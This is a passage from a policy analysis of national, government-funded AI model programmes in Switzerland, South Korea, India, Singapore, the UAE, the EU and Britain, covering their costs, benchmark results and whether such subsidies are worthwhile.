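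But defence alone is too small a market to pay for a foundation model. Suppose each user pays $240 a year, half of which covers inference. Armed forces with 200,000 users would contribute $24 million a year to development, enough for the $19 million adaptation described earlier. A programme costing $1 billion a year would need more than 8 million users.

To reach that number, governments would have to include ordinary office work, where a preference for European models is hardest to justify. A 10% margin on a $240 subscription costs at most $24. But if an official costs $80,000 a year and the European model saves 1% less of their working time, the agency loses $800, which is more than it would save if the European model were free.

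Brookings argues that guaranteed public contracts would give developers steady revenue and data from real use, which could help them improve. A temporary handicap might then be worth accepting. Governments can check whether the handicap is temporary by testing the models on government tasks at each contract renewal. *EuroExec* (2026) offers one way to do this. Experts scored and ranked the answers that Mistral Large, Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and three other models gave to questions that European executives face.

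A guaranteed market is most likely to support a useful model if the contract sets a minimum standard, lets several qualifying suppliers compete and allows agencies to leave if the model falls below that standard. If officials must use the national model whatever its quality, the developer can keep their business without improving the model.

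## What national model programmes have spent and produced

Government-funded models have so far cost far less than a frontier programme. Most come from small teams with at most a few thousand chips.

| Programme | Public money and computing | What the teams trained | Results against foreign models | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland (Apertus) | More than 10 million GPU-hours, plus research grants | 8 and 70 billion parameters, from scratch | Behind Llama and Qwen models of similar size | Over 4 million downloads, at least 70 deployments |
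| South Korea | About ₩530 billion ($390 million) planned | Several large models, from scratch | Solar Open 2 about level with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Korean | Little public data |
| India | About $1.25 billion for the whole IndiaAI Mission | Sarvam 30B and 105B, from scratch | Sarvam's speech model level with Gemini in Hindi, ahead in smaller languages | Some government services |
| Singapore (SEA-LION) | S$70 million ($52 million) at launch | Mostly adapted foreign models | Well ahead of Nvidia's base model in Burmese and Tamil | Basis for an Indonesian model |
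| United Arab Emirates (Falcon) | $300 million pledged, about 7 million GPU-hours for one model | Up to 180 billion parameters, from scratch | Slightly ahead of Llama 2 in 2023 | Downloads only |
| Britain | £500 million investment fund | No national model | None | None |

The sums in the second column aren't directly comparable. India's figure covers much more than models, for example, and Switzerland contributed mostly time on a supercomputer it already owned.

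### Switzerland

Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. Training used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 GPUs in Alps, a public supercomputer (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). Christoph puts the computing at more than 10 million GPU-hours, which would be worth about $20 million at $2 an hour. The federal institutes also gave CHF 20 million to the wider research programme behind the model.

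The Apertus team trained two models from scratch, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the text was not in English. The models are fully open. Besides the weights, the team published the training code, intermediate versions of the models and the scripts to rebuild the training data, so outsiders can check what went into them. The team left out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their text, including older copies of those sites. It also used a training method that hides some tokens from the model to keep it from memorising passages. This worked even for texts the model saw 128 times, with a few exceptions such as Shakespeare and the Bible, which appear across the web in slightly different versions.

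Apertus came out in September 2025. Its developers compared it with other open models by average score out of 100 on each group of tests.

| Tests | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 63.4 | 68.4 | 68.8 | 64.1 |
| Coding and mathematics | 54.4 | 74.3 | 74.6 | 76.3 |
| Reasoning and following instructions | 61.8 | 83.8 | 79.4 | 80.8 |
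| Cultural knowledge | 61.5 | 69.6 | 66.8 | 65.9 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 67.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 | 65.6 |

Meta's Llama 3.3 was nine months old by then, yet it answered questions about Switzerland better than Apertus, the Swiss model. A shortage of computing power probably doesn't explain the gap, since Meta trained a model of the same size on a similar amount of text. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most of the other models had been through extra reinforcement learning, which improves coding and mathematics, and that Apertus had not. This is a less convincing explanation for the gap on questions about Switzerland.

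Apertus did better in Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language. The team measured translation with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine's wording matches a human translation. Apertus 70B scored 44.7 translating standard written Romansh into German, and Llama 3.3 scored 35.6. Apertus scored 15.2 translating German into Sursilvan, a regional variety, and Llama scored 11.9.

In July 2026 the team released Apertus 1.5, a further-trained version of the first model that can also process images. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* puts the extra training for the 70B model at 2 trillion tokens, about 13% of the original amount. Bilingual raters gave its translations into Sursilvan 77.1 out of 100, up from 51.8 for the 2025 version, according to *Lia Rumantscha*, a Swiss news report from October 2026. The umbrella organisation for Romansh speakers attributes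 the improvement to training material from its own translation project with the University of Zurich. The published ratings don't include foreign models, so they don't show whether Apertus is still ahead of them.

Apertus has the best-documented use of any programme here. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports more than four million downloads but says weaknesses on key tasks limit the model's competitiveness. Ibrahim also reports that Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred adapted versions. The canton of Ticino uses one for in-house translation, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*.

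ZüriCityGPT, a chatbot about Zurich's public services, runs on a foreign model rather than Switzerland's Apertus. It used an OpenAI model for most of July 2026 and switched to a newer one, GPT-5.6 Luna, on 31 July, according to Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (2026). Imanol Schlag, one of the developers of Apertus, describes the project as "not about competing with frontier models from private companies" in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026).

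### South Korea

South Korea made companies compete for public support. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. It planned to spend about ₩530 billion by 2027, largely on computing, data and staff, and to drop the weaker teams at regular evaluations. The ministry also lends GPUs to academic researchers through the project. One group used them for *North or South?* (2026), a study of how well language models understand North Korean language and society.

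The ministry dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI at the first evaluation, in January 2026. NC AI scored too low. Naver Cloud had used a ready-made component from Alibaba's Qwen to process images, which broke the rule that teams must develop their models independently. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage stayed in, and the ministry later added another start-up, Motif Technologies.

Upstage, one of the surviving teams, has most recently produced Solar Open 2, a mixture-of-experts model with 250 billion parameters, of which it uses 15 billion for each token (*Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, Upstage Solar Team, 2026). Upstage copied about 2.3% of the parameters from its own previous model and trained the rest from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens. Training took about a sixth as many operations as training Apertus 70B, by the usual rule of thumb and counting only the parameters used for each token. More than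 80% of the text in the main training stage was English, even though the model is meant to excel in Korean.

Upstage tested the model in July 2026 on nine Korean benchmarks, covering general knowledge, culture, mathematics, law, finance, medicine and office work. Three of the nine are Upstage's own.

| Model | Average of all nine | Average without Upstage's own three |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open 2 | 85.4 | 83.9 |
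| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 84.9 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80.8 | 83.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.6 | 67.9 |

Solar Open 2 comes first with or without Upstage's own tests, but leaving them out shrinks its lead over GPT-5.4 mini from 4.6 points to less than one. Most of the difference comes from a test of office work, on which Solar Open 2 scored 86.8 and GPT-5.4 mini 59.4. That may be a real strength, because Upstage trained the model specifically for such work, but somebody else needs to confirm it. The two American models are their makers' small, cheap versions, so the results don't show how Solar Open 2 compares with the best models available.

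Upstage also ran a blind comparison on 835 turns of Korean conversation. The judges preferred Solar Open 2 in 44.1% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 26.6%. Upstage attributes the result partly to Korean norms, such as which view of a disputed Korean issue an answer should present. If that is right, multiple-choice tests don't measure some of what a national model offers.

In English, Solar Open 2 beat Mistral Medium 3.5 on 15 of 16 benchmarks, again in Upstage's own tests. It trailed DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 12. All these figures measure what the models can do, but there is little public information on how many Koreans use any of the competition's models.

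### India

The Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about ₹10,372 crore ($1.25 billion) over five years. The budget covers model development, subsidised computing for start-ups, public datasets and training courses. In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build a national language model and gave it access to 4,096 H100 chips for six months. If the chips ran continuously, they would provide about 18 million chip-hours, more than the minimum figure for Apertus.

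Sarvam had already adapted one of Mistral's models. With the mission's support, it trained two mixture-of-experts models from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Their tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, covers all 22 of India's officially recognised languages, according to *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a separate Tamil model. BharatGen, a consortium led by universities, has taken a similar approach with smaller models. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) reports that over a quarter of the first model's training text was in Indian languages. A later model has 17 billion parameters and covers English and all 22 languages.

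The clearest comparison with a foreign model is in speech recognition, which matters in India because many people there would rather talk to a computer than type. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) compares Sarvam's speech model, Saaras v3, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and IndicConformer, an open Indian model. The figures are word error rates, the number of mistakes per hundred words, so lower is better.

| Language | Gemini 3 Flash | Saaras v3 | IndicConformer |
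|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 14.5 | 14.5 | 13.8 |
| Bengali | 24.7 | 25.0 | 22.7 |
| Gujarati | 19.1 | 19.5 | 19.0 |
| Kannada | 32.9 | 31.2 | 28.4 |
| Assamese | 23.2 | 19.1 | 18.5 |
| Konkani | 80.9 | 57.3 | 53.5 |

Gemini is about as good as Sarvam's speech model in Hindi, Bengali and Gujarati, which have tens or hundreds of millions of speakers, but falls behind in Assamese and Konkani. The Konkani result rests on only 11 minutes of audio. The test comes from the makers of a fourth system, SraVaani, so they had no obvious reason to favour Sarvam or Google. But it doesn't measure how well Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model writes or reasons.

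The agency that runs Aadhaar, India's national identity system, agreed in 2025 to use Sarvam's technology for voice services in several languages. The number of people who use those services is not public, nor is the share of the work that the new models do.

### Singapore

Singapore launched its programme in December 2023 with S$70 million for two years. The national research programme AI Singapore trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch, with up to 7 billion parameters. Since then, it has adapted other developers' models. Version 3 used Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, as *SEA-LION* (2025) describes. Version 4 used Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, according to *OpenSeal* (2026). AI Singapore has also adapted Apertus, and it chose Nvidia's Nemotron 3 for version 4.8 in September 2026. Singapore has therefore not relied on any single foreign developer.

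Adapting Nvidia's models took little computing. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (AI Singapore, 2026) lists the number of GPUs and the hours for each stage. Further pre-training of two models, with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters, took about 9,600 GPU-hours, and post-training took roughly 3,600 more. The total of about 13,000 is less than a seven-hundredth of what Apertus used and would cost less than $50,000 to rent. These figures exclude failed experiments, staff and Nvidia's spending on the original models. Post-training also relied on a larger Nvidia model to score the smaller models' answers.

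AI Singapore tested the results on SEA-HELM, its own set of tests in seven languages. The larger model's average rose from 49.3 to 63.4.

| Language | Nemotron 3 Super (120B) | SEA-LION v4.8 (120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| Tamil | 21.8 | 56.4 |
| Thai | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Vietnamese | 55.3 | 70.4 |
| Malay | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| Filipino | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Indonesian | 70.8 | 73.1 |

The gains are largest where Nvidia's model was weakest. The Filipino score improved even though the further pre-training included no dedicated Filipino text, so some of the benefit carried over from other languages. The smaller model improved less, from 46.9 to 51.6, and its Thai score fell from 62.9 to 62.6.

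The report compares SEA-LION version 4.8 only with Nvidia's models, so the results show that adaptation helped, but not that SEA-LION is better than Gemini or Qwen in Thai or Burmese.

Downloads are again the easiest measure of use to find, but SEA-LION has one prominent user, the Indonesian technology company GoTo. GoTo worked with the telecoms operator Indosat to build its Sahabat-AI models on an earlier version of SEA-LION.

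### The United Arab Emirates

Abu Dhabi's government-backed Technology Innovation Institute makes the Falcon models. In 2024 the emirate pledged $300 million to a foundation that supports the models. The largest, Falcon 180B, came out in September 2023. According to Hugging Face's announcement, training it took about 7 million GPU-hours on up to 4,096 GPUs rented from Amazon.

Falcon 180B briefly led Hugging Face's ranking of open models, with 68.7 points to 67.4 for Meta's Llama 2 70B. It was two and a half times as large as Llama 2 70B and took about four times as much computing to train. The institute has since concentrated on smaller models, including one for Arabic. It reports tens of millions of downloads across the Falcon family, but downloads don't measure how many people or organisations use the models.

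In the Swiss tests, Saudi Arabia's ALLaM-7B scored 55.2 on cultural knowledge, compared with 58.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and 60.4 for Qwen3 8B. These scores are averages over many languages and cultures, so a model built for Arabic might do much better on an Arabic test.

### Projects with European funding

The EU has mostly supported research consortia. OpenEuroLLM began in February 2025 with about 20 partners and has a budget of €37.4 million, a little over half of it from the EU. A separate team trained the EuroLLM models from scratch, partly on a European public supercomputer in Barcelona.

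Hernández-Cano and colleagues, the Swiss team behind Apertus, compared their model with others. A preview of EuroLLM-22B scored 57.0 on cultural knowledge and 53.0 on coding and mathematics. Google's Gemma 3 12B, about half its size, scored 63.4 and 71.1. Teuken-7B, from a German-funded project to cover the EU's official languages, scored 49.7 and 27.7, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 58.2 and 60.0. The Swiss team ranked the American and Chinese models above its own as well.

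Germany has continued with Soofi S, a newer model. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) presents the work of a team from public research institutes, universities and companies. The model concentrates on German and English, while Apertus is meant to cover more than a thousand languages.

### Britain

Britain considered a national model early but didn't build one. In February 2023 an executive from the telecoms company BT told MPs that the country needed its own "BritGPT". Two months later the government set up a £100 million taskforce, partly to develop national capability in foundation models. The taskforce turned to safety research and became what is now the AI Security Institute. In August 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion of planned spending on public computing, although it later revived plans for a supercomputer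 in Edinburgh.

Britain's main programme is now the UK Sovereign AI Fund, which has £500 million to invest in start-ups, at up to £10 million each. Foundation models are one of its five priorities, alongside computing, health, scientific discovery and safety. Each start-up can also get up to 1 million GPU-hours on public supercomputers. At the utilisation assumed earlier, that would be just about enough to pre-train a model like Solar Open 2, with nothing left for experiments or post-training. The fund could help a company that has found a cheaper way to train models, but it isn't designed to pay for a national model.

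In an open letter in the autumn of 2026, executives at companies including BT, Leonardo and HPE asked for at least £20 billion over five years in public investment, guaranteed purchases and co-investment (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). That is 40 times the size of the fund. Most of the money would go on computing, power, data centres and networks, which several of the signatories sell. The letter also asked for financial backing for British-led models.

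In November the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, published a roadmap for a medium-sized open-weight model. Building it would put Britain closer to Switzerland or South Korea than to the developers of frontier models.

### Have foreign models caught up in local languages?

National developers often justify their models by pointing to languages that foreign companies neglect. One reason for the neglect is that developers build a tokenizer mainly from the languages they have the most text in, so it breaks words in other languages into many small pieces, called tokens. Upstage found that foreign tokenizers need 1.2 to 1.9 times as many tokens as its own for the same Korean text. Nvidia's tokenizer needs about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer for Khmer, Lao and Tamil. Since suppliers charge by the token, a Khmer speaker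 could pay several times as much for the same answer, and the model can handle less text at once.

A developer that trains a model from scratch can design a better tokenizer, while one that adapts a foreign model usually keeps the existing tokenizer because replacing it means retraining parts of the network. AI Singapore kept Nvidia's tokenizer for this reason and thinks it may be lowering the model's scores in Tamil and Burmese.

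Machine translation is making it easier to overcome a shortage of training text. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how Nvidia generated about 2.8 trillion tokens in 22 Indian languages, mostly from English documents. Sarvam trained its first small model on about 4 trillion tokens in total. A foreign company can now produce training text in Indian languages on the scale of a national programme, though Nvidia used only part of its collection for any one model, and machine translations may miss local knowledge.

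The best foreign models in these tests perform about as well as the national ones in Korean and Hindi, but at least some capable foreign models remain far behind in Burmese, Tamil and Konkani. The last direct comparison for Romansh dates from 2025.

### What the record leaves out

Download counts are the most common evidence of use, but they measure it poorly. An automated system may download the same model hundreds of times, while a ministry could serve thousands of officials from a single copy. Better measures would be the number of regular users, the amount of text a model processes and the tasks it has taken over from foreign models. Switzerland may soon have better information on what users think of Apertus. In September 2026, the technology company Proton agreed to give the Apertus researchers feedback volunteered by users, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons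 KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

Most of the scores come from the developers. They choose the tests, the rival models and the settings, and Upstage and AI Singapore also wrote some of the tests. The Apertus team reduced the risk of flattering results by holding back some benchmarks until development was over, and the results on those were similar. Outside checks often measure something other than the models' abilities. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), for instance, grades the public summary of the model's training data.

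The choice of comparison models also makes it hard to tell how far behind the frontier these national models are. The Swiss results above include no closed models, Upstage's results for Solar Open 2 include only small ones, and the SEA-LION comparison is limited to Nvidia's models. A useful test would have someone other than the developer run a national model, the best open-weight model and the best closed model on the same local tasks on the same date.

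Spending is also hard to compare because Switzerland contributed mainly computing time, South Korea's companies add their own money to the state's, and India's headline figure covers an entire national programme. None of the totals gives the full cost of a single model, including staff, failed experiments and the chips needed to run it for users.

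## When public money for a national model is wasted

A government wastes money on a national model if spending it another way would have done more for the same goal, so even a model that works well can be a waste. Suppose a ministry wants a model that answers tax questions in the national language. If a $19 million adaptation of an open-weight model would do that as well as a $1 billion programme, the programme wastes $981 million. A project that fails may still have been a reasonable bet when the government funded it.

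The comparison should include the cost of raising the money. Taxes discourage some work and investment, so an extra dollar of revenue costs the economy more than a dollar. Singh and Sengupta cite a 1987 estimate that each extra rupee of public money cost India between 1.54 and 2.17 rupees. On that estimate, a ₹10 billion programme would need to produce benefits worth at least ₹15.4 billion.

Singh and Sengupta also propose a rule for dividing a budget between data, computing, models and norms. They assume that spending on each has diminishing returns:

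Capacity = 1 − e^(−a × spending)

Here e is about 2.718, and a measures how well the country turns money into capacity. The first rupee adds the most, so a government should spend each additional rupee on whichever of the four would gain most from it. If even the first rupee for models would achieve less than it costs, models should get nothing. The formula also assumes that a country with both data and computing gains some control over models without extra spending on them, which favours funding data and computing first.

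They don't estimate *a* for any country, so a finance ministry can't use the rule to decide how much to spend. Before Sarvam released its larger models, they judged that India would gain little from its own foundation models and should adapt models for health, farming and welfare instead.

### What can justify a subsidy

Companies already make AI models without public money, so a government needs a reason to pay for another one. Economists usually look for something worthwhile that private companies would not do on their own.

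| Reason for a subsidy | What a national model offers | What might do the same for less |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits the developer can't charge for | Free weights, published methods, trained staff | Public datasets, research grants, shared computing |
| Investors won't fund a worthwhile project | Money for a promising developer | Loans, or investment alongside private money |
| Security | A model the state trusts with sensitive work | Stored open-weight models and secure data centres |

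A fully open model such as Apertus clearly meets the first condition, because anyone can learn from its training code and data without paying. But that includes people in other countries. AI Singapore has adapted Apertus, so Swiss taxpayers have paid for something that helps Singapore, and Switzerland can use other countries' open models in the same way. A government that funds an open model therefore gets only part of the benefit, and other governments can get much of it without paying.

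Datasets are a safer investment. A collection of recordings in a minority language can improve any model, domestic or foreign, so it keeps its value even if the national developer fails. Christoph cites Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand that built a speech dataset and licensed it on terms that keep the benefits with Māori communities.

Training a model also gives engineers experience, but they can leave. Lu and colleagues warn that losing one lead architect can delay a frontier project by months or even years. A team that adapts open models learns many of the same skills on a smaller budget, though not how to manage a large training run.

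The argument that governments should fund AI developers because private investors won't is weaker than it was a few years ago. Z.ai's soaring share price shows that investors will back a company behind the leaders if they expect it to succeed. When they turn down a national developer, they may be right that it would lose money. The argument is more plausible for a new team in a country with few technology investors, but a government can test it by offering to match private money. If nobody else will invest on those terms, officials should check whether they have information that investors lack.

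Security is the best reason to fund a model, because companies don't bear all the harm when a country loses a vital service. But as the fallback calculations showed, security mainly justifies a model for a few sensitive tasks.

### The argument that most national models are a waste

Critics of national models argue that a country can import good models cheaply, that models quickly become outdated, that national budgets are too small to compete, and that money spent on adoption does more good.

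Public money for a national model is wasted for most everyday work, because open-weight models are free to download and the price of using closed ones keeps falling. The exceptions are languages that foreign models handle badly and any use a supplier might cut off.

Lu and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often replace or withdraw a version within a year. They are right that a government model that doesn't keep up will gradually lose its users, except where the model only has to do a fixed job.

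Critics support the third claim by comparing public budgets with the spending of American companies. The development website ICTworks contrasts India's $1.25 billion programme with the $690 billion that the four largest American cloud companies were projected to invest in 2026. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) warns that for most countries a foundation model could become "an expensive exercise in futility". The warning is fair for governments that hope to match the leaders. But Upstage, one of several teams sharing about $390 million of planned South Korean support, roughly matched DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Korean. The $690 billion also pays for data centres that serve customers around the world, which a national developer doesn't need.

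The claim about adoption matters most because it suggests a better use for the money. *For Most Countries, AI Sovereignty Is an Illusion. Resilience Is Real* (Lang, Langione and colleagues, 2026), an article from the consulting firm BCG, recommends South Korea's AI vouchers. A small or medium-sized company can get up to 200 million won (about $140,000) to buy AI products from approved suppliers. The 530 billion won that South Korea planned for its model competition would pay for 2,650 maximum-value vouchers.

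BCG says that evaluations and industry reports show faster adoption and better performance among companies that would otherwise have put off the investment, but it gives no figures. According to TechRadar's *Countries building national LLMs for ‘AI sovereignty’ are ‘doomed,’ analyst says*, South Korea's broader voucher schemes for digital technology have reached 127,000 businesses. That figure doesn't measure how much more those businesses produced. A voucher is also wasted if the company would have bought the same software without it.

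Suppliers may also capture part of the subsidy. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) studies this with a mathematical model of a developer that sets a fee and chooses how open to make its system. A subsidy lowers what the customer pays, but the developer still receives the full fee, and the extra demand can make a high fee more profitable. In some cases customers adapt the system less and society is worse off, even before counting the cost of the subsidy. This risk should be smaller where vouchers can also pay for services built on free open-weight models, because customers can then refuse the high fee.

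South Korea pays for both vouchers and models, so its example doesn't show which is better. Brazil has made a clearer choice, with about 65% of its $4.3 billion AI programme going to business projects and training, according to BCG. Brazil's results could help settle the question if someone compares companies that received money with similar ones that did not.

Australia has had much the same debate. An article from the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, argued in about 2024 against a national foundation model. It said that Australia lacked the necessary data and that taxpayers might object to the cost. It also said that nobody knew whether selling AI would ever be profitable, so the government might have to support the developer for many years, and that a new technique could make the investment obsolete. The article recommended spending on data sharing and on attracting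 skilled people.

It also warned that if many governments funded models, the world might end up with too many. That would hurt countries that sell models but help those that buy them, which gives Australia another reason to import. The national science agency, CSIRO, took the other side. TechRepublic's *Time for APAC Region to Build Its Own AI Foundation Models* quotes its concern that dependence on overseas models "creates sovereign capability risks". The private company Maincode has since built an Australian model called Matilda. According to BCG, even Matilda's backers now accept that they need foreign partners and foreign training data to keep it competitive.

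A cheaper option is to pay for tests instead of models. *Stop funding national champions, fund benchmarks*, an essay from April 2026, suggests that a country spend $100 million over five years on difficult tests of its language, law and medicine. Regulators and public buyers would then require a minimum score. In the essay's main example, French doctors write 3,000 medical questions for $10 million to $20 million, and companies must pass the test before selling diagnostic software in France. OpenAI and its rivals would pay to improve their own models.

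The essay claims that minimum scores would work about 100 times better than funding a national champion, but it doesn't calculate that figure. It cites OpenAI's score on a test in Hausa, a West African language, which rose from 6.1% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 71.4% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o was a much better model overall, so the test may have had little to do with the improvement. Minimum scores would also work better for France than for a country whose market matters less to suppliers, and they wouldn't keep any models running if suppliers cut off access. Still, they look like good value for a government that mainly wants better answers in its own language.

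### The steel mill that the World Bank advised against

The Australian article says that AI developers, like steelmakers, need long-term public support. *Against Comparative Advantage* uses a steelmaker to argue the opposite. When South Korea wanted to build a large steel mill in the late 1960s, the World Bank advised against it because it saw no comparative advantage there. A country has a comparative advantage in the goods it makes relatively efficiently, and the standard advice is to specialise in those and import the rest. South Korea had no iron ore, little capital and a small domestic market. It built the mill anyway, and in 1981 the World Bank described the mill's owner, POSCO, as the world's most efficient steel producer.

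The essay concludes that governments can create a comparative advantage through their investments. Its writer worked on the British taskforce that decided "BritGPT" was not worth the money, and does not automatically support national models.

POSCO had a lot of help. According to *Case Study of POSCO* (Lee and Lee, 2009), President Park Chung-hee diverted about $100 million of Japan's compensation for colonial rule to the project, and Japanese engineers designed the first plant and trained its workers. The state also gave POSCO cheap loans and cut its rail costs by 40% and its port costs by 50%. The state had sold its shares by 2000, for a net gain estimated in the paper at about 2 trillion won after adjusting for the timing of payments. That estimate covers the state's investment in the company but excludes the rail and port discounts.

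One successful company proves little, because steel mills that failed are rarely written about. Better evidence comes from the wider programme South Korea ran from 1973 to 1979 to promote steel, shipbuilding, electronics and other heavy industries. Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, compared these industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing before and after the programme began. The promoted industries expanded their output by over 100% relative to the others, and their labour productivity was more than 15% higher. Some of the benefits appeared only after the programme ended, so an early evaluation would have missed them.

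Munseob Lee (2023), in *Industrial Policy*, also found that output and labour productivity grew faster. But large business groups moved money between their own companies, and too much went to the wrong places. As a result, the promoted industries did not get significantly more output from their combined labour and capital. Lane found lasting gains of this kind in individual plants. Both findings could be right if plants improved while the money was badly divided among them.

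Industrial policy can therefore work, at least in some respects. Whether it would work for AI models depends on how closely they resemble steel.

AI teams learn by doing, as steelworkers do. POSCO's workers needed 32.65 hours for each ton of steel shipped in 1975 and 9.62 hours in 1984. The second version of Apertus was much better at Romansh than the first. But a few dozen researchers hold most of an AI team's experience, and American companies can hire them away. Thousands of workers shared POSCO's knowledge, and they had fewer places to go.

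**The pace of the leaders.** Over nine years, Japanese steelmakers cut the labor needed to make a ton of steel from 10.8 to 6.5 hours, or about 5% a year. South Korea's POSCO cut its hours by about 13% a year, enough to halve the ratio between its hours and Japan's. In AI, the leaders' research budgets at least double every year. Followers have stayed within months of them by copying published methods, but have not overtaken them.

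**Export markets.** Lane reports that Korean planners chose steel partly because exports would allow large-scale production. Customers will buy steel from the second-best producer if it is cheap enough, and POSCO could sell cheaply because its labour cost $7.06 per ton in 1973, compared with $23.83 in Japan. A national AI developer buys the same chips as everyone else, competes for the same researchers and has to sell against free open-weight models. Lu and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had 88% of the market for business API access to models. Some foreign customers may want a supplier that is neither American nor Chinese, but Mistral is already competing for them.

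A model may be out of date within a year, leaving the state less time to earn its money back than it had with a steel mill, which can produce for decades. The team, its data and its software last longer, so *Against Comparative Advantage* proposes a permanent laboratory rather than a single model.

The comparison with POSCO fails on exports and product lifetime, and holds only partly on learning. POSCO also succeeded by becoming the best in the world, while the laboratory in *Against Comparative Advantage* would leave the frontier to American companies and try to improve on the best open models. That aim is more realistic, but POSCO's success is not a precedent for it.

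Lane explains that South Korea started its programme because it feared losing American military protection, much as governments now fear losing American AI. Its planners knew they couldn't yet make advanced weapons, so they started with the materials that weapons require. A government today could likewise start with computing, data and adapting existing models, and decide later whether to train its own.

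### Christoph's budget test

In August 2026, Joel Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, proposed a test for finance ministries to apply before approving any spending on sovereign AI. A ministry should ask which national objective the spending serves, and through what steps. It should also ask how much bargaining power the spending would create, whether the country could use that power, and what the same money would achieve in its next-best use, including uses outside AI.

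Christoph defines a government as having bargaining power when the other side would lose more by walking away. Something that many other countries also have may be useful, but it doesn't give a government bargaining power.

A government can pay for bargaining power it already has, as Japan did. In 2024 a state-backed fund bought JSR, which makes light-sensitive coatings for chip production, for $6 billion. Japan could already restrict exports of these coatings, and had done so against South Korea in 2019 without spending any public money. Christoph thinks owning the company added little. He suggests looking for cheaper sources of bargaining power, such as land, water and electricity for data centres, as long as the government doesn't give their value away through tax breaks.

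He thinks Apertus should count as spending on research or setting standards, not on sovereignty. Switzerland gave the model away, so it has nothing to withhold. For a similar amount, it could have bought access to stronger models, but it instead got more independence from closed suppliers and a model that others can build on.

The verdict seems right, but the reason is incomplete. A good enough substitute gives a country bargaining power even if it has nothing to withhold, as the earlier negotiation example showed. Apertus gives Switzerland little bargaining power because free models from Meta and Alibaba beat it on most tests, not because its weights are public. Switzerland may have gained a little in Romansh, where Apertus did better than Llama.

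### Paying in stages

Christoph accepts that a strict test would have rejected some investments that later paid off. He suggests treating uncertain projects as options, where the government pays a small amount now for the right to do more later. Each should have a limit on losses and a date on which the government renews or closes it.

A made-up example shows how much a government can gain by funding a model in stages. Suppose a developer needs $100 million for a first model and $900 million more for one that ministries would use. There is a 20% chance that the finished model will be worth $3 billion and an 80% chance that it will be worth nothing. A government that commits the whole $1 billion at the start loses $400 million on average. Now suppose the government can tell from the first model whether the project will succeed, and stops if it won't. It always spends the first $100 million,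 but it spends the other $900 million only in the 20% of cases where the finished model will be worth $3 billion, so it gains $320 million on average.

The gain depends on officials stopping the projects that are going to fail. If they carry on with half of them, the average result is a loss of $40 million. Ministers who have announced a national model will be reluctant to close it, so they should set the conditions for continued funding before they pay. For example, an outside tester could compare the model with the best open-weight alternative on local tasks, and the developer could report how many people use it regularly.

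South Korea dropped two of its five teams at the first evaluation, which shows that a government can stop funding teams it has backed. But ranking the teams only shows which is best. The ministry also needs to judge whether the best team is good enough to keep funding.

### Who gains from the advice

Some of the most enthusiastic supporters of national AI sell the equipment for it. ICTworks reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told a summit in Dubai in February 2024 that every country needs sovereign AI. He also told the UAE's AI minister that building a model around the national language was "not that costly, it is also not that hard". *Buying a Data Center Doesn't Make You Sovereign* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a sponsored article by Nvidia and the computer maker HPE that defined sovereign AI as owning and controlling the infrastructure for developing it, which both companies sell.

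Researchers and developers can have a financial interest in this funding too. Seulgi Son, a reporter for the Korean news site DigitalToday, writes that a state research institute recommended concentrating investment on AI models and cloud computing. The institute based its report on a survey of 38 AI experts, some of whom work for companies or universities that could receive the money.

The critics aren't neutral either. BCG advises companies on adopting AI. The AI Adoption Initiative commissioned Oxford Economics' *The economics of sovereign AI* (2026), which models the cost of slower adoption. That report warns about full self-sufficiency, which few governments are attempting. *Why full AI self-sufficiency would hold Asia Pacific back*, also from Oxford Economics, accepts that targeted domestic investment can help.

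This is a good reason for a finance ministry to ask for figures and check them with someone who won't be paid if the project goes ahead, though it doesn't show that either side is wrong.

### Three budgets

The test gives different answers for different sums. Suppose a government has $100 million, $5 billion or $100 billion to spend over five years.

| Total | Per year | For comparison | Maximum-size Korean vouchers it could buy |
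|---|---|---|---|
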